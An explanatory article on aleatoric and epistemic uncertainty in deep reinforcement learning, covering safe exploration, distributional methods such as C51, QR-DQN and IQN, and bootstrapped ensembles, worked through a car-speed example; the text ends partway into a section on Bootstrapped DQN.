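# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, and how they bear on failures during training

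## Two kinds of uncertainty and the cost of learning by trial

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that makes decisions, learns from the results of its own actions. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network stores what the agent has learned. Such agents play chess, Go and the video game Dota 2 at a very high level, and researchers also train them to drive cars and control robots. Because these agents learn by trial, they make mistakes during training. A mistake may cause a crash on a real road, while in a simulator it wastes little more than computing time.

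An agent can be unsure about the result of an action for two reasons. The result may be partly random, so the agent stays unsure however long it trains. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, from *alea*, the Latin for dice. The agent may also have tried the action too few times to know what usually happens. This is epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks with more experience. Many proposals for making agents safer during training depend on estimating one or both kinds and treating them differently.

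### States, rewards and values

At each step, an agent observes a state *s* (for a car, perhaps its own speed and the positions of nearby vehicles), takes an action *a*, receives a numerical reward *r*, and moves to a new state *s′*. Its policy π is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The states, actions, rewards, and probabilities of moving from one state to the next together form a Markov decision process.

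The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, and the return measures how well it does. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from a given point on:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The same action can lead to different returns, so most algorithms work with the mean return. The value function Q(s, a) is the mean return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy afterwards.

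Nobody hands the agent this function, so it has to learn it, and it does so without waiting for the full return to come in. After each step it computes a temporal-difference target, which is the reward it has just received plus its own discounted estimate for the next state:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum runs over the actions available in the next state. Suppose the agent values an action at 5, takes it, receives a reward of 1, and values the best action in the next state at 6. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so training moves the estimate of 5 up towards 6.4. The deep Q-network (DQN), which many later methods modify, computes these estimates with a neural network trained to reduce the squared difference between estimate and target.

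When a target includes the agent's own estimate, it can pass on errors in that estimate. Lockwood and Si (2022), in *A Review of Uncertainty for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how taking the maximum of several noisy estimates systematically pushes values upwards, because the largest estimate tends to be too large. The DQN computes its targets from an older copy of the network, which it refreshes periodically, so that the targets do not shift with every update. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, compare the procedure to ordinary regression, where a model also fits predictions to targets. In reinforcement learning, however, the agent's exploration determines which targets it trains on.

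The replay buffer stores past steps, each recorded as state, action, reward and next state, and the agent trains on random batches drawn from it. Epsilon-greedy exploration is the simplest way to make the agent try different actions. With a small probability ε the agent takes a random action, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value. The random choice ignores everything the agent has learned, so an action that has ended badly a thousand times is as likely to come up as one the agent has never tried.

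### Driving slowly or fast

The rest of the discussion uses a small example. An agent makes the same trip repeatedly, choosing each time between two speeds. Driving slowly always returns 4. Driving fast returns 6 with probability 0.95 and −10, for a crash, with probability 0.05, so its mean return is 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 10 = 5.2. An agent that maximizes only the mean return drives fast and crashes on average once every twenty trips. A risk-averse agent might choose the certain return of 4 instead.

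The agent does not start out with these numbers, and a handful of trips can mislead it in either direction. It has about a 60% chance of making ten fast trips without a crash, in which case its average for fast driving is 6 and it has no evidence of danger. About one agent in five will crash exactly once in its first five fast trips, which gives it an average of 2.8 and makes fast driving look worse than slow. If it then always takes the action with the higher average, it never drives fast again and never corrects the mistake.

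### Randomness and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty here is the spread in the return caused by randomness that more data would not remove. After a million fast trips, the agent knows the crash rate very precisely but still cannot tell whether the next trip will end in a crash. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data and shrinks as the agent learns. Early on, the agent cannot tell a crash rate of 5% from one of 15%, which matters because slow driving has the higher mean return when the crash rate is above 12.5%.

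Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the two kinds of uncertainty in their standard survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Someone about to flip a coin cannot know whether it will land heads or tails, which is aleatoric uncertainty. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but this uncertainty is epistemic because a dictionary can resolve it. They also explain why a single probability cannot capture the difference. If one coin is known to be fair and another's bias is completely unknown, averaging over one's beliefs gives a probability of one half for heads in both cases, so the result doesn't reflect the ignorance about the second coin. An agent that keeps only one number per action likewise cannot distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty.

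Lockwood and Si trace aleatoric uncertainty in reinforcement learning to rewards, observations and actions, any of which may be random. Chess has none, while there is plenty in poker and in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which a "fog of war" hides parts of the map. Researchers sometimes add randomness on purpose. An agent can memorise a winning sequence of moves in a deterministic Atari game, so some benchmarks use "sticky" actions, where the game occasionally repeats the previous action whatever the agent chooses. Lockwood and Si also warn that further training does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. A DQN can forget how to handle early situations after a long stretch of training on later ones, and its epistemic uncertainty then rises again.

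### The hidden car

In *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) illustrate the distinction with a self-driving car, which they later test in simulation. When the car approaches an intersection with a blocked view, the uncertainty about whether another vehicle will come out is aleatoric. A speeding driver creates epistemic uncertainty if the car has trained only on normal traffic.

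The first case is less clear than it looks, because whether the uncertainty is aleatoric depends on what the agent can sense. Suppose a building blocks the view. The other vehicle's position at that moment is not random, but an agent that sees only through its own windscreen can't tell whether a car is coming. However many trips it makes, it can learn only how often one comes out, so its uncertainty is aleatoric. Most of that uncertainty would disappear for an agent with access to a camera on the far corner.

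Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that adding features lowers aleatoric uncertainty and raises epistemic uncertainty. In their example, two classes of data points overlap when a model measures one feature and separate cleanly when it measures two. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) gives a more everyday example. A model given only the price and floor area of a house cannot reliably predict whether the house will sell within a month, since identical entries in its data have different outcomes. Adding the house's location explains much of the variation, but a richer description takes more data to learn from. A car with a new corner camera, for example, has to learn what the camera's pictures mean for its driving before it can use them.

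The division therefore depends on what the agent observes and how the modeller chooses to represent its situation. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes the division as a decision about where to stop refining the analysis, not a property of the world.

Whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty also depends on where the data come from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small construction. A hidden fair coin flip determines the labels in one region of the data but has no effect in a second region, and all the training examples come from the second. The learner's uncertainty about the first region is entirely epistemic, because knowing the result of the flip would remove it. More examples from the second region would never reduce this uncertainty, but a single example from the first would eliminate it. Young therefore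 splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that only data from a different source would remove.

This result matters more for reinforcement learning than for most of machine learning because the agent's policy determines what data it collects. An agent that has settled on driving slowly collects data only on slow trips, and even a million of them would not reduce its uncertainty about driving fast. Epistemic uncertainty shrinks with learning only if the agent keeps visiting situations it knows little about, which in the driving example means accepting some crashes.

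### Is the distinction worth keeping?

Some researchers think the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" now do more harm than good. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) collects contradictory definitions from the literature. In one of its examples, a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two models, one that gives an event probability 0 and another that gives it probability 1. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement among the remaining models, but close to its minimum if it is defined as the number of remaining models, and both definitions have serious defenders.

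Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to estimate separately. Kirchhof and colleagues cite tests by Mucsányi and colleagues of twelve methods that output a score for each, in which the rank correlation between the two scores was between 0.8 and 0.999. Scores so closely correlated can hardly be measuring two different things. Kirchhof and colleagues also discuss a chatbot that can ask its user a follow-up question. Its uncertainty about the answer is irreducible given only the conversation so far, but reducible if it can ask. Similarly, a driver who can edge forward to see round the building can reduce uncertainty that is irreducible from where the car is now.

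In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers use only two words for many distinct quantities. "Aleatoric", for instance, has meant the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, the uncertainty a model would still have after infinite data, and a current estimate of that remaining uncertainty, all of which can differ. They propose starting from the decision at hand and the loss attached to each possible result. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best available action, and its reducible part is the amount by which further data, gathered in a specified way, is expected to lower that loss.

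In the driving example, suppose the agent thinks the crash rate of fast driving is equally likely to be 5% or 20%. The average is 12.5%, which gives fast and slow driving the same mean of 4. If the agent could learn the true rate, it would drive fast in the good case, for 5.2, and slowly in the bad one, for 4, which averages 4.6. Learning the rate is therefore worth 0.6 per trip. Now suppose the agent thinks the rate is either 1% or 5%. Fast driving has the higher mean either way, so an agent interested only in the mean gains nothing by finding out which is true. Ensembles and similar methods would show epistemic uncertainty in both situations.

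Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), writing for structural engineers in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, defended the distinction before these critiques appeared, and they concede much of the criticism. They accept that the label depends on whether the modeller sees a way to reduce the uncertainty, and they find the distinction useful for that reason, since it shows where effort could help. They also point out that ignorance can make random events statistically dependent, which matters for safety. Suppose one agent knows that the crash rate on fast trips is 5%, while another thinks it equally likely to be 0 or 10%. Both expect one crash in twenty fast trips, but the chance of four or more is about 1.6% for the first agent and about 6.6% for the second, because a dangerous road is dangerous on every trip. Treating the second agent's ignorance as independent chance on each trip would underestimate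 the risk of four or more crashes by a factor of about four.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman allow that the reason for uncertainty may not matter to an agent that must decide immediately. It starts to matter once the agent can wait, refuse, or gather information, and a learning agent is nearly always gathering information. Another trial of an uncertain action teaches the agent something if it has hardly tried the action, but teaches little and may end in a crash if the action is uncertain because its outcome is random. Among the critics, Bickford Smith and colleagues would replace the vocabulary but grant that separating the sources of uncertainty is clearly useful for choosing new data, and Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the two terms provided that authors define them each time.

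That seems about right for an agent learning to drive. Once its designers have fixed the sensors and the description of the state, it is reasonably definite what further experience could and could not teach it. Uncertainty about the hidden car is then aleatoric for that agent. It remains open whether a trained network can estimate this uncertainty separately from its epistemic uncertainty, and the correlations that Mucsányi and colleagues found are a reason to test whether it can.

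### What training costs

*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) describes safe exploration as collecting informative experience while avoiding catastrophic failures. It places the main difficulty early in training, when the agent inevitably enters states it knows little about.

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, in which each step carries a cost *c* as well as a reward. A policy π has an expected discounted reward J_r(π) and an expected discounted cost J_c(π), and the agent must maximise J_r(π) while keeping J_c(π) at or below a budget β. In the driving example, a crash could have a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0. With a budget of 0.05 per trip, the agent can drive fast every time. With a budget of 0.02, it can drive fast on at most 40% of trips, so the best policy chooses fast driving with probability 0.4, for a mean return of 4.48. Algorithms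 often replace the constraint with a weight λ on cost and maximise J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − β), adjusting λ during training until the policy stays within the budget. When λ is 24, fast and slow driving give the same value of this objective, and at any higher λ the agent drives slowly.

The budget applies to the final policy, but during training the agent acts on every policy in a series π₁, π₂, …, π_last. The cost of the final policy, J_c(π_last), measures how the agent will behave after training. The cumulative training cost is proportional to the sum J_c(π₁) + J_c(π₂) + … + J_c(π_last).

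The number of crashes during training and the crash rate of the final policy can rank two agents in opposite orders. Suppose two agents each make 10,000 trips. The first drives fast for 2,000 trips and slowly from then on, so it crashes about 100 times during training but ends with a policy that never crashes. The second drives fast on one trip in ten throughout. It crashes only about 50 times, but its final policy still crashes once in 200 trips. Random exploration also causes crashes. An agent that prefers slow driving throughout but explores with ε = 0.1 will drive fast on about 500 of its 10,000 trips and crash about 25 times. Those crashes are not counted when its final policy is evaluated with exploration turned off.

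According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), benchmarks usually report the return and cost of the final policy, although Achiam and Amodei had proposed averaging the cost over the whole of training. The 2024 paper argues that isolated lapses and one long unsafe stretch can produce the same average, so it proposes also measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps. Mani and colleagues similarly worry that a policy with a low expected cost may occasionally produce a disastrous episode, so they aim to control the worst episodes as well as the total cost.

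A stricter standard requires every policy used during learning to be safe, which rules out learning from early crashes. *DOPE* (2021) adopts this standard and has to assume that the agent knows one safe policy from the start, because an agent that does not know how its environment works cannot tell which policies are safe. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts from a policy trained offline, before the agent begins to explore, and reports experiments in which the agent improved on that policy while satisfying the constraint throughout learning. For the driving agent, slow driving would be a safe starting point, but somebody would have to tell the agent so, because an agent that learns about crashes only from its own experience has to crash at least once.

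## Learning the distribution of returns

An agent that stores only the mean return of each action records 5.2 for driving fast, although every fast trip returns either 6 or −10. The standard deviation of those returns is 16 × √(0.95 × 0.05), or about 3.49, and slow driving has a standard deviation of zero. Distributional value learning keeps the whole return distribution of each action, so the crash appears as a separate peak at −10 with a probability of 5%. DeepMind (2017) described its researchers' work on the method and called the mean of such different outcomes an "unrealisable average".

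*A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) plots the return distributions learned by an agent playing Space Invaders. At one moment, three of the actions would have fired the laser too early and eventually lost the game. The agent's distributions for those three actions put substantial probability on a return of zero, separate from the higher returns that follow if the player survives.

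### An equation for distributions

Temporal-difference targets come from Bellman's equation, in which the value of an action is its mean reward plus the discounted mean value of whatever comes next. Bellemare and colleagues built their method on a version without the means, the distributional Bellman equation:

Z(s, a) =ᴰ R(s, a) + γ Z(S′, A′)

Z(s, a) is the random return whose mean is Q(s, a). R(s, a) is the reward for the step, which may also be random. S′ is the next state, A′ is the action the policy gives there, and Z(S′, A′) is the return from that point on. The raised D stands for equality in distribution: both sides take the same values with the same probabilities, though they may differ in any one instance. The randomness comes from the reward, the next state and action, and the return that follows them.

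Suppose the agent first pulls out of a garage, with a reward of −0.5, and then drives fast, and let γ be 0.9. Discounting shrinks the possible returns of 6 and −10 to 5.4 and −9, and the reward shifts them to 4.9 and −9.5. Their probabilities stay at 0.95 and 0.05. The mean is 4.18, the same as the ordinary Bellman equation gives (0.9 × 5.2 − 0.5), but the distribution also shows the possible crash a step in advance. If the garage opened onto several roads, its return distribution would be a mixture of theirs, weighted by how often the agent takes each one.

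Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation to any initial guess at the return distributions converges to the true distributions. They measured error by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into another, multiplied by how far it moves. Each application multiplies the largest such error by at most γ.

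The guarantee is weaker for an agent that is still improving its policy. Its means converge to the best achievable values, but its distributions may never converge. Suppose the crash rate were 12.5%, so that both speeds had a mean of 4. If the agent broke the tie differently after each update, the distribution at the garage would alternate between a guaranteed 3.1 and a gamble between 4.9 and −9.5, while the mean stayed at 3.1. Bellemare and colleagues constructed a similar example but left open whether such instability matters in practice.

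In principle, Z contains only aleatoric uncertainty. Bellemare and colleagues stress that it describes randomness in the agent's interactions with its environment, not how much the agent knows about the environment. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts Z with a distribution over values, meaning the possible mean returns. Uncertainty about the mean is epistemic. For example, an agent that thinks crash rates of 5% and 20% are equally likely doesn't know whether the mean return of fast driving is 5.2 or 2.8. At either rate, each return is still either 6 or −10 by chance, which is aleatoric uncertainty.

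### C51: probabilities on fixed returns

A computer cannot store an arbitrary distribution, so practical methods approximate it. C51, the agent that Bellemare and colleagues tested most fully, uses 51 fixed return values, called atoms, which run from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.4. For each action, the network outputs 51 probabilities that add up to 1. The agent multiplies each atom by its probability and adds the results to get the action's mean return, then picks the action with the highest mean, as a DQN would.

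To learn from a step in the replay buffer, C51 finds the action with the highest mean return in the next state and takes the distribution for that action. It multiplies all 51 atoms by γ and adds the reward. The shifted atoms rarely coincide with the original ones, so a projection step moves their probability back to the original atoms. This step moves any value below −10 or above 10 to the nearer end of the range, and splits the probability of every other value between the two nearest atoms, with more going to the closer one.

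In the garage example, the shifted value 4.9 falls between the atoms at 4.8 and 5.2. It is three times as close to 4.8, so three quarters of its 0.95 probability (0.7125) goes to 4.8 and one quarter (0.2375) goes to 5.2. The value −9.5 falls between −9.6 and −9.2, so its 0.05 is split in the same way, with 0.0375 going to −9.6 and 0.0125 to −9.2. Training then adjusts the network's 51 probabilities towards these targets with the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for sorting inputs into classes.

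Splitting preserves the mean but widens the distribution slightly each time. Moving out-of-range values to the end of the range can do more harm. If a crash returned −100, C51 would record it as −10. The true mean return of fast driving would be 0.7, far below that of slow driving, but the agent would still estimate 5.2. Whoever sets the range therefore has to know the worst possible return in advance.

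The projection also left a gap between theory and practice. The convergence proof uses the Wasserstein distance, but C51 does not minimise it, because its gradients are biased when estimated from sampled steps and would lead the agent to the wrong distribution. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later supplied convergence theory for such methods. It showed that the equation and the projection together have to shrink errors, not just the equation.

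### QR-DQN: returns at fixed probabilities

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) reversed the roles of returns and probabilities. Its quantile regression DQN (QR-DQN) assigns a fixed probability of 1/N to each of N return values and learns the values, so it doesn't require choosing a range of returns or projecting onto a grid.

Each value estimates a quantile of the return distribution. The quantile at level τ is the return that a fraction τ of outcomes fall at or below, so the median is the quantile at level 0.5. QR-DQN uses the levels (2i − 1)/(2N), for i from 1 to N, which are the midpoints of N equal slices of probability. With five values, the levels are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Dabney and colleagues proved that, among all sets of N equally likely values, the quantiles at these levels have the smallest Wasserstein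 distance to the return distribution.

The network learns the quantiles with the quantile regression loss. For an estimate θ and a sampled return z, let u = z − θ. The loss is

ρ(u) = τu if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ)|u| if u < 0.

At level 0.1, a return above the estimate pushes it up with a force of 0.1, and a return below it pushes it down with a force of 0.9. The forces balance when nine returns lie above the estimate for every one below, which puts the estimate at the 0.1 quantile. More generally, let F(θ) be the probability of a return at or below θ. Raising θ a little changes the average loss at the rate

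(1 − τ)F(θ) − τ(1 − F(θ)) = F(θ) − τ.

As θ increases, the loss therefore falls while F(θ) is below τ and rises once F(θ) is above it, so its minimum is at the τ-quantile. With squared error, the gradient from each sample also grows with the sample's distance from θ, so the minimum is at the mean instead.

For fast driving at level 0.025, an estimate of −10 has an average loss of 0.95 × 0.025 × 16 = 0.38, and an estimate of 6 has an average loss of 0.05 × 0.975 × 16 = 0.78, so −10, the return from a crash, is the better estimate. At level 0.1 the losses are 1.52 and 0.72, so 6 is better.

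The number of levels therefore determines which dangers the agent can represent. With five levels, the lowest is 0.1 and all five values are 6, so the learned distribution has no spread and a mean of 6 even after a million trips. With twenty levels, one value is −10 and nineteen are 6, which reproduces the true mean and standard deviation. With the 200 levels that Dabney and colleagues used on Atari games, ten values are −10, but the learned distribution would still leave out a crash that happened once in a thousand trips, because the lowest level is 0.0025.

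Here too, the agent uses temporal-difference targets instead of complete returns. It picks the next action with the highest mean, takes the N values for that action, discounts each one and adds the reward. It then compares every current estimate with every target. Under the plain quantile loss, an estimate moves in proportion to τ minus the fraction of targets below it, so the update depends only on the signs of the errors.

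Dabney and colleagues suspected that this constant force would hamper a neural network when its estimate was close to the answer, so they also tried the quantile Huber loss, a smoothed version that behaves like a squared error for errors smaller than 1. Its median score on Atari was 211% of the human baseline, against 199% for the unsmoothed loss. However, the estimate that minimizes it is no longer exactly a quantile. In the driving example, the estimate at level 0.1 moves from 6 to about 5.5.

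The learned distribution was also checked directly in a small two-room grid, where wind and random moves made the returns vary. The policy was fixed, each state had its own table entry, and 1,000 simulated runs provided an estimate of the true distribution. Over 10,000 episodes, 32 learned quantiles moved close to this estimate. This is good evidence that the rule works when the policy stays the same and every state gets plenty of data, but an agent early in training has neither advantage.

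### IQN: the quantile level as an input

In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) made the quantile level an input to the network. An implicit quantile network (IQN) takes a state and any level τ between 0 and 1, and outputs the return at that level for each action. For fast driving, a well-trained network would output −10 at τ = 0.01 and 6 at τ = 0.5.

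The network has the same image-processing layers as a DQN, which turn the game screen into a list of features. A small extra layer computes 64 cosines of multiples of τ and turns them into a list as long as the feature list. The network multiplies the two lists entry by entry and passes the result through its final layers. In training, the agent draws one set of random levels for its estimates and another for its targets, and applies the quantile Huber loss to every pair of estimate and target. To choose an action, it averages the outputs at 32 random levels. It can also average over only low levels, which gives the mean of the worst outcomes, known as CVaR.

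Accuracy in IQN depends on the size of the network and the amount of training, and no longer on a fixed number of quantile levels. IQN can estimate the quantile at level 0.001, but the estimate is unreliable if the agent has hardly ever encountered an event that rare.

Dabney and colleagues compared these agents on 57 Atari games, giving scores as percentages of a human baseline:

| Agent | Fixed in advance | What the network learns | Mean score | Median score |
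|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Nothing | One mean per action | 228% | 79% |
| C51 | 51 return values | A probability for each value | 701% | 178% |
| QR-DQN | 200 quantile levels | A return for each level | 864% | 193% |
| IQN | Nothing | A return for any level | 1,019% | 218% |

The scores come from the best point each agent reached and do not measure failures during training. The number of training runs ranged from one for DQN and C51 to five for IQN.

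Later work has mostly refined the quantile approach. QR-DQN can estimate a 0.3 quantile that is higher than its 0.5 quantile, and *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) describes variants that prevent this crossing. It also describes a network that learns quantiles together with expectiles, the counterparts of quantiles under an asymmetric squared error.

### Twenty drives without a crash

All of these methods learn from the trips the agent has made. The probability that twenty fast trips include no crash is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In that case, the agent's data consist of twenty returns of 6. C51 fitted to them would put all its probability on the atom at 6, every quantile of QR-DQN would be 6, and IQN would output 6 at every level. The estimated standard deviation would be zero, although the true value is 3.49, and fast driving would look better than slow driving and just as safe.

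With the same number of trips, about 38% of agents would see exactly one crash and learn the right distribution by luck. About 19% would see two, which gives a crash rate of 10% and a standard deviation of 4.8. The remaining 7.5% would see three or more and learn a lower mean for fast driving than for slow driving. An agent's group cannot be identified from a single learned distribution. An agent needs 59 fast trips for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash.

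A learned return distribution can mislead a cautious agent, especially early in training, when the distribution is least reliable. Suppose an agent avoids actions whose returns have a wide spread. If it has driven fast on twenty trips without crashing, and each trip gave the same return, the learned spread is zero and the agent would not avoid driving fast. Twenty trips are too few to rule out a crash, but this uncertainty is epistemic, and the return distribution does not represent it.

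### Other sources of spread

Scarce data can also make the learned spread too wide. Before a network has trained on a state, the values it outputs there depend on its random starting weights and on what it has learned elsewhere, so its quantiles may be far apart for reasons unrelated to the environment. In *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2020) warn that the variance of the quantiles mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in unfamiliar states, and they prove that one network's variance is a biased estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

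A changing policy adds spread to the learned distribution of returns. Suppose the agent has recently switched between slow and fast driving, and its estimate at the garage averages over targets from both periods. The estimate may then assign half of the probability to the return from slow driving and half to the two returns from fast driving. A policy that always drives at one speed would not produce that distribution. The spread added by switching should fade if the policy settles.

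The Atari games in the C51 experiments were deterministic, yet Bellemare and colleagues found that the learned distributions often looked like broad bell curves. They attributed this to repeatedly discounting returns and splitting probability between atoms. Splitting a value between atoms 0.4 apart adds at most 0.04 to the variance, but each state's variance also includes the discounted variance of the next state, so the additions accumulate. With γ = 0.99, the total can reach 0.04/(1 − 0.99²), or about 2, which is a standard deviation of about 1.4 even when the game has no randomness.

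Some of the spread in the learned distribution reflects real uncertainty, even in a deterministic game. In Pong, the exact timing of a reward depends on parts of the machine's memory that the agent cannot observe. Bellemare and colleagues found two peaks in the learned distribution around that moment, one for a reward still to come and one for a reward already received. That spread is aleatoric for this agent, like the uncertainty about the car behind the building.

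### What quantile learning converges to

Even with unlimited data and a fixed policy, the learning rule can introduce errors. Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, studied the rule behind QR-DQN in the simplest setting, where a table stores separate quantiles for each state. They proved that the estimates converge with probability 1 to a set of fixed points, which are estimates that the rule leaves unchanged on average. The proof requires rewards to have a finite mean but not a finite variance, because each update has a limited size.

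In general, these fixed points differ from the true return distribution. At each step the rule keeps only a few quantiles of the next state's distribution, and the resulting errors build up from state to state.

Rowland and colleagues give an example with two states, whose rewards are 2 and −1, and γ = 0.9. An agent that stayed in the first state forever would have a return of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, but the true return is below 20 with probability 1. With only two quantile levels, the rule still puts half of the probability on exactly 20, because the upper estimate in the first state is used in its own target and the only solution to θ = 2 + 0.9θ is 20. Other estimates use this one in their targets, so they become too high as well. With 100 levels the fit is very close, although one estimate is still 20.

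They also bound the error. For *m* levels, the Wasserstein distance between the fixed point and the true distribution is at most

(V_max − V_min) / (2m(1 − γ)),

where V_max and V_min are the highest and lowest conceivable returns. In the example these are 20 and −10. The bound is 75 for two levels, which is useless because the whole range is only 30, but it falls to 1.5 for 100 levels and 0.15 for 1,000. The bound is tighter if the environment soon becomes deterministic, since quantile learning then stops adding error, whereas a method with fixed atoms keeps spreading its probability out.

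The bound is on the average error over the distribution, so it can be small even when the estimate of a rare disaster is badly wrong. Suppose a crash has a 1% probability and a return of −10. An estimate that assigns that 1% to a return of 6 instead, and is otherwise correct, omits the crash but has a Wasserstein distance of only 0.16 from the true distribution.

Until recently, it was unclear how fast the estimates converge. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* that, with a well-chosen learning rate, the error after T updates shrinks in proportion to √(m/T), apart from logarithmic factors, where m is the number of levels. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many updates, and keeping the same accuracy with twice as many levels takes about twice as many updates. Like the earlier proof, this one assumes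 that the estimates are stored in a table and the policy is fixed, so it does not cover a neural network whose policy changes while it learns.

### Better scores from the mean alone

C51, QR-DQN and the standard form of IQN all choose actions by the mean return, yet they score far above DQN. In simple settings, however, learning the rest of the distribution makes no difference. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Castro and Bellemare, 2019) proves that an ordinary learner and a distributional one, given identical experience, have the same means after every update and so would choose the same actions. The proof assumes a table of states, fixed atoms that cover all possible returns, and a projection that preserves the mean. The same result holds for some simple linear models. Where the two methods did differ, the distributional one sometimes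 did worse.

That suggests the gains on Atari come from the way distributions interact with deep networks. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) offers one explanation. A network trained only on means learns to distinguish states whose means differ. It does not learn to distinguish a road with a certain return of 5.2 from a road with the same mean return and a 5% risk of a crash. A network trained on distributions has to distinguish them, and the features it learns may be useful elsewhere. Bellemare and colleagues suggest several other reasons, including that predicting a distribution gives the network a more stable target and that the cross-entropy loss is easy to minimise.

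Dabney and colleagues used IQN to test whether the benefit came from making many predictions at once. If so, it should vanish when the agent samples just one quantile level for its estimate and one for its target. On six games, that agent still finished with about three times the score of DQN. The number of predictions mattered more early in training, when larger samples clearly sped up learning.

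Quantile learning can improve estimates of the mean return even without a neural network. In *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation*, Rowland, Tang and colleagues (2023) compared it with ordinary temporal-difference learning in nine small environments, using 128 quantiles and repeating each run 1,000 times. Averaging the quantiles often gave a more accurate estimate when rewards or transitions were random, especially when extreme rewards were common. The ordinary method was far better in the fully deterministic environment. These results are consistent with those of Lyle and colleagues, whose proofs concern fixed atoms.

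The likely reason is the size of the updates. Suppose an agent with a learning rate of 0.1 estimates a return of 6 for fast driving, then crashes and receives -10. Ordinary learning moves the estimate by a tenth of the error, from 6 to 4.4. Quantile learning responds only to the sign of the error, so no quantile moves by more than 0.1. This makes the mean less erratic when outcomes are noisy, but a first crash may barely change what the agent does next.

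None of these explanations requires the learned distribution to be accurate, so high scores are weak evidence that its spread reflects real danger. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, gives this as one reason to check learned distributions against actual outcomes.

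## Training an ensemble on resampled experience

An agent that has driven fast twenty times and crashed once estimates a mean return of 5.2. Another agent that has crashed a hundred times in two thousand fast trips estimates the same return distribution, but from far more evidence. A bootstrapped ensemble, which is several value networks each trained on a different random resample of the agent's experience, can distinguish the two cases. The spread among the networks' predictions, called ensemble disagreement, is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

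### Resampling twenty trips

Statisticians use the bootstrap to find out how much an estimate would vary if they collected their data again. They draw *n* observations at random from the original *n*, putting each one back after drawing it, so some turn up several times and others not at all. They recompute the estimate on this resample and repeat the procedure many times. The spread of the results approximates the spread they would see across fresh data sets.

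One of the twenty fast trips ended in a crash, so each draw picks the crash with probability 0.05. About 36% of full resamples omit it, 38% contain it once, 19% twice and 7.5% at least three times, the same odds as for twenty new trips with a 5% crash risk each. Networks trained on these resamples would estimate the mean return of fast driving at 6, 5.2, 4.4, and 3.6 or less, respectively. Only the last group would estimate a higher return for slow driving.

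The standard deviation of these estimates is 3.49/√20, or about 0.78. With a hundred crashes in two thousand trips, it would be 3.49/√2000, or about 0.078. The returns have a standard deviation of 3.49 in both cases, so more trips reduce the disagreement among the estimates but not the spread of the returns.

The ensemble's disagreement also approximates the spread of a Bayesian posterior, the distribution of beliefs about an unknown quantity after seeing the data. If an agent starts out believing that all crash rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives its belief about the mean return a standard deviation of 0.96 after one crash in twenty trips, and 0.078 after a hundred in two thousand. The ensemble's disagreement is somewhat smaller than the first figure and almost exactly equal to the second.

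In one simple setting the match is exact. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider linear predictions with Gaussian noise of known variance σ² and a Gaussian prior of variance λ on the parameters. For each member, they add fresh noise of variance σ² to every observed value, draw random parameters θ̃ from the prior, and choose the θ that minimises

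(sum of squared errors) + (σ²/λ)‖θ − θ̃‖².

The resulting θ is a random draw from the exact posterior. There is no such proof for deep networks, and Osband and colleagues present the result only as a sanity check that several other methods fail.

### Bootstrapped DQN

Drawing a complete new resample each time the replay buffer grows would be awkward, so *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband et al., 2016) uses random masks. With each experience, the agent stores a mask containing a 0 or 1 for each ensemble member. A member trains on the experience only if its entry is 1, which happens with probability *p*.

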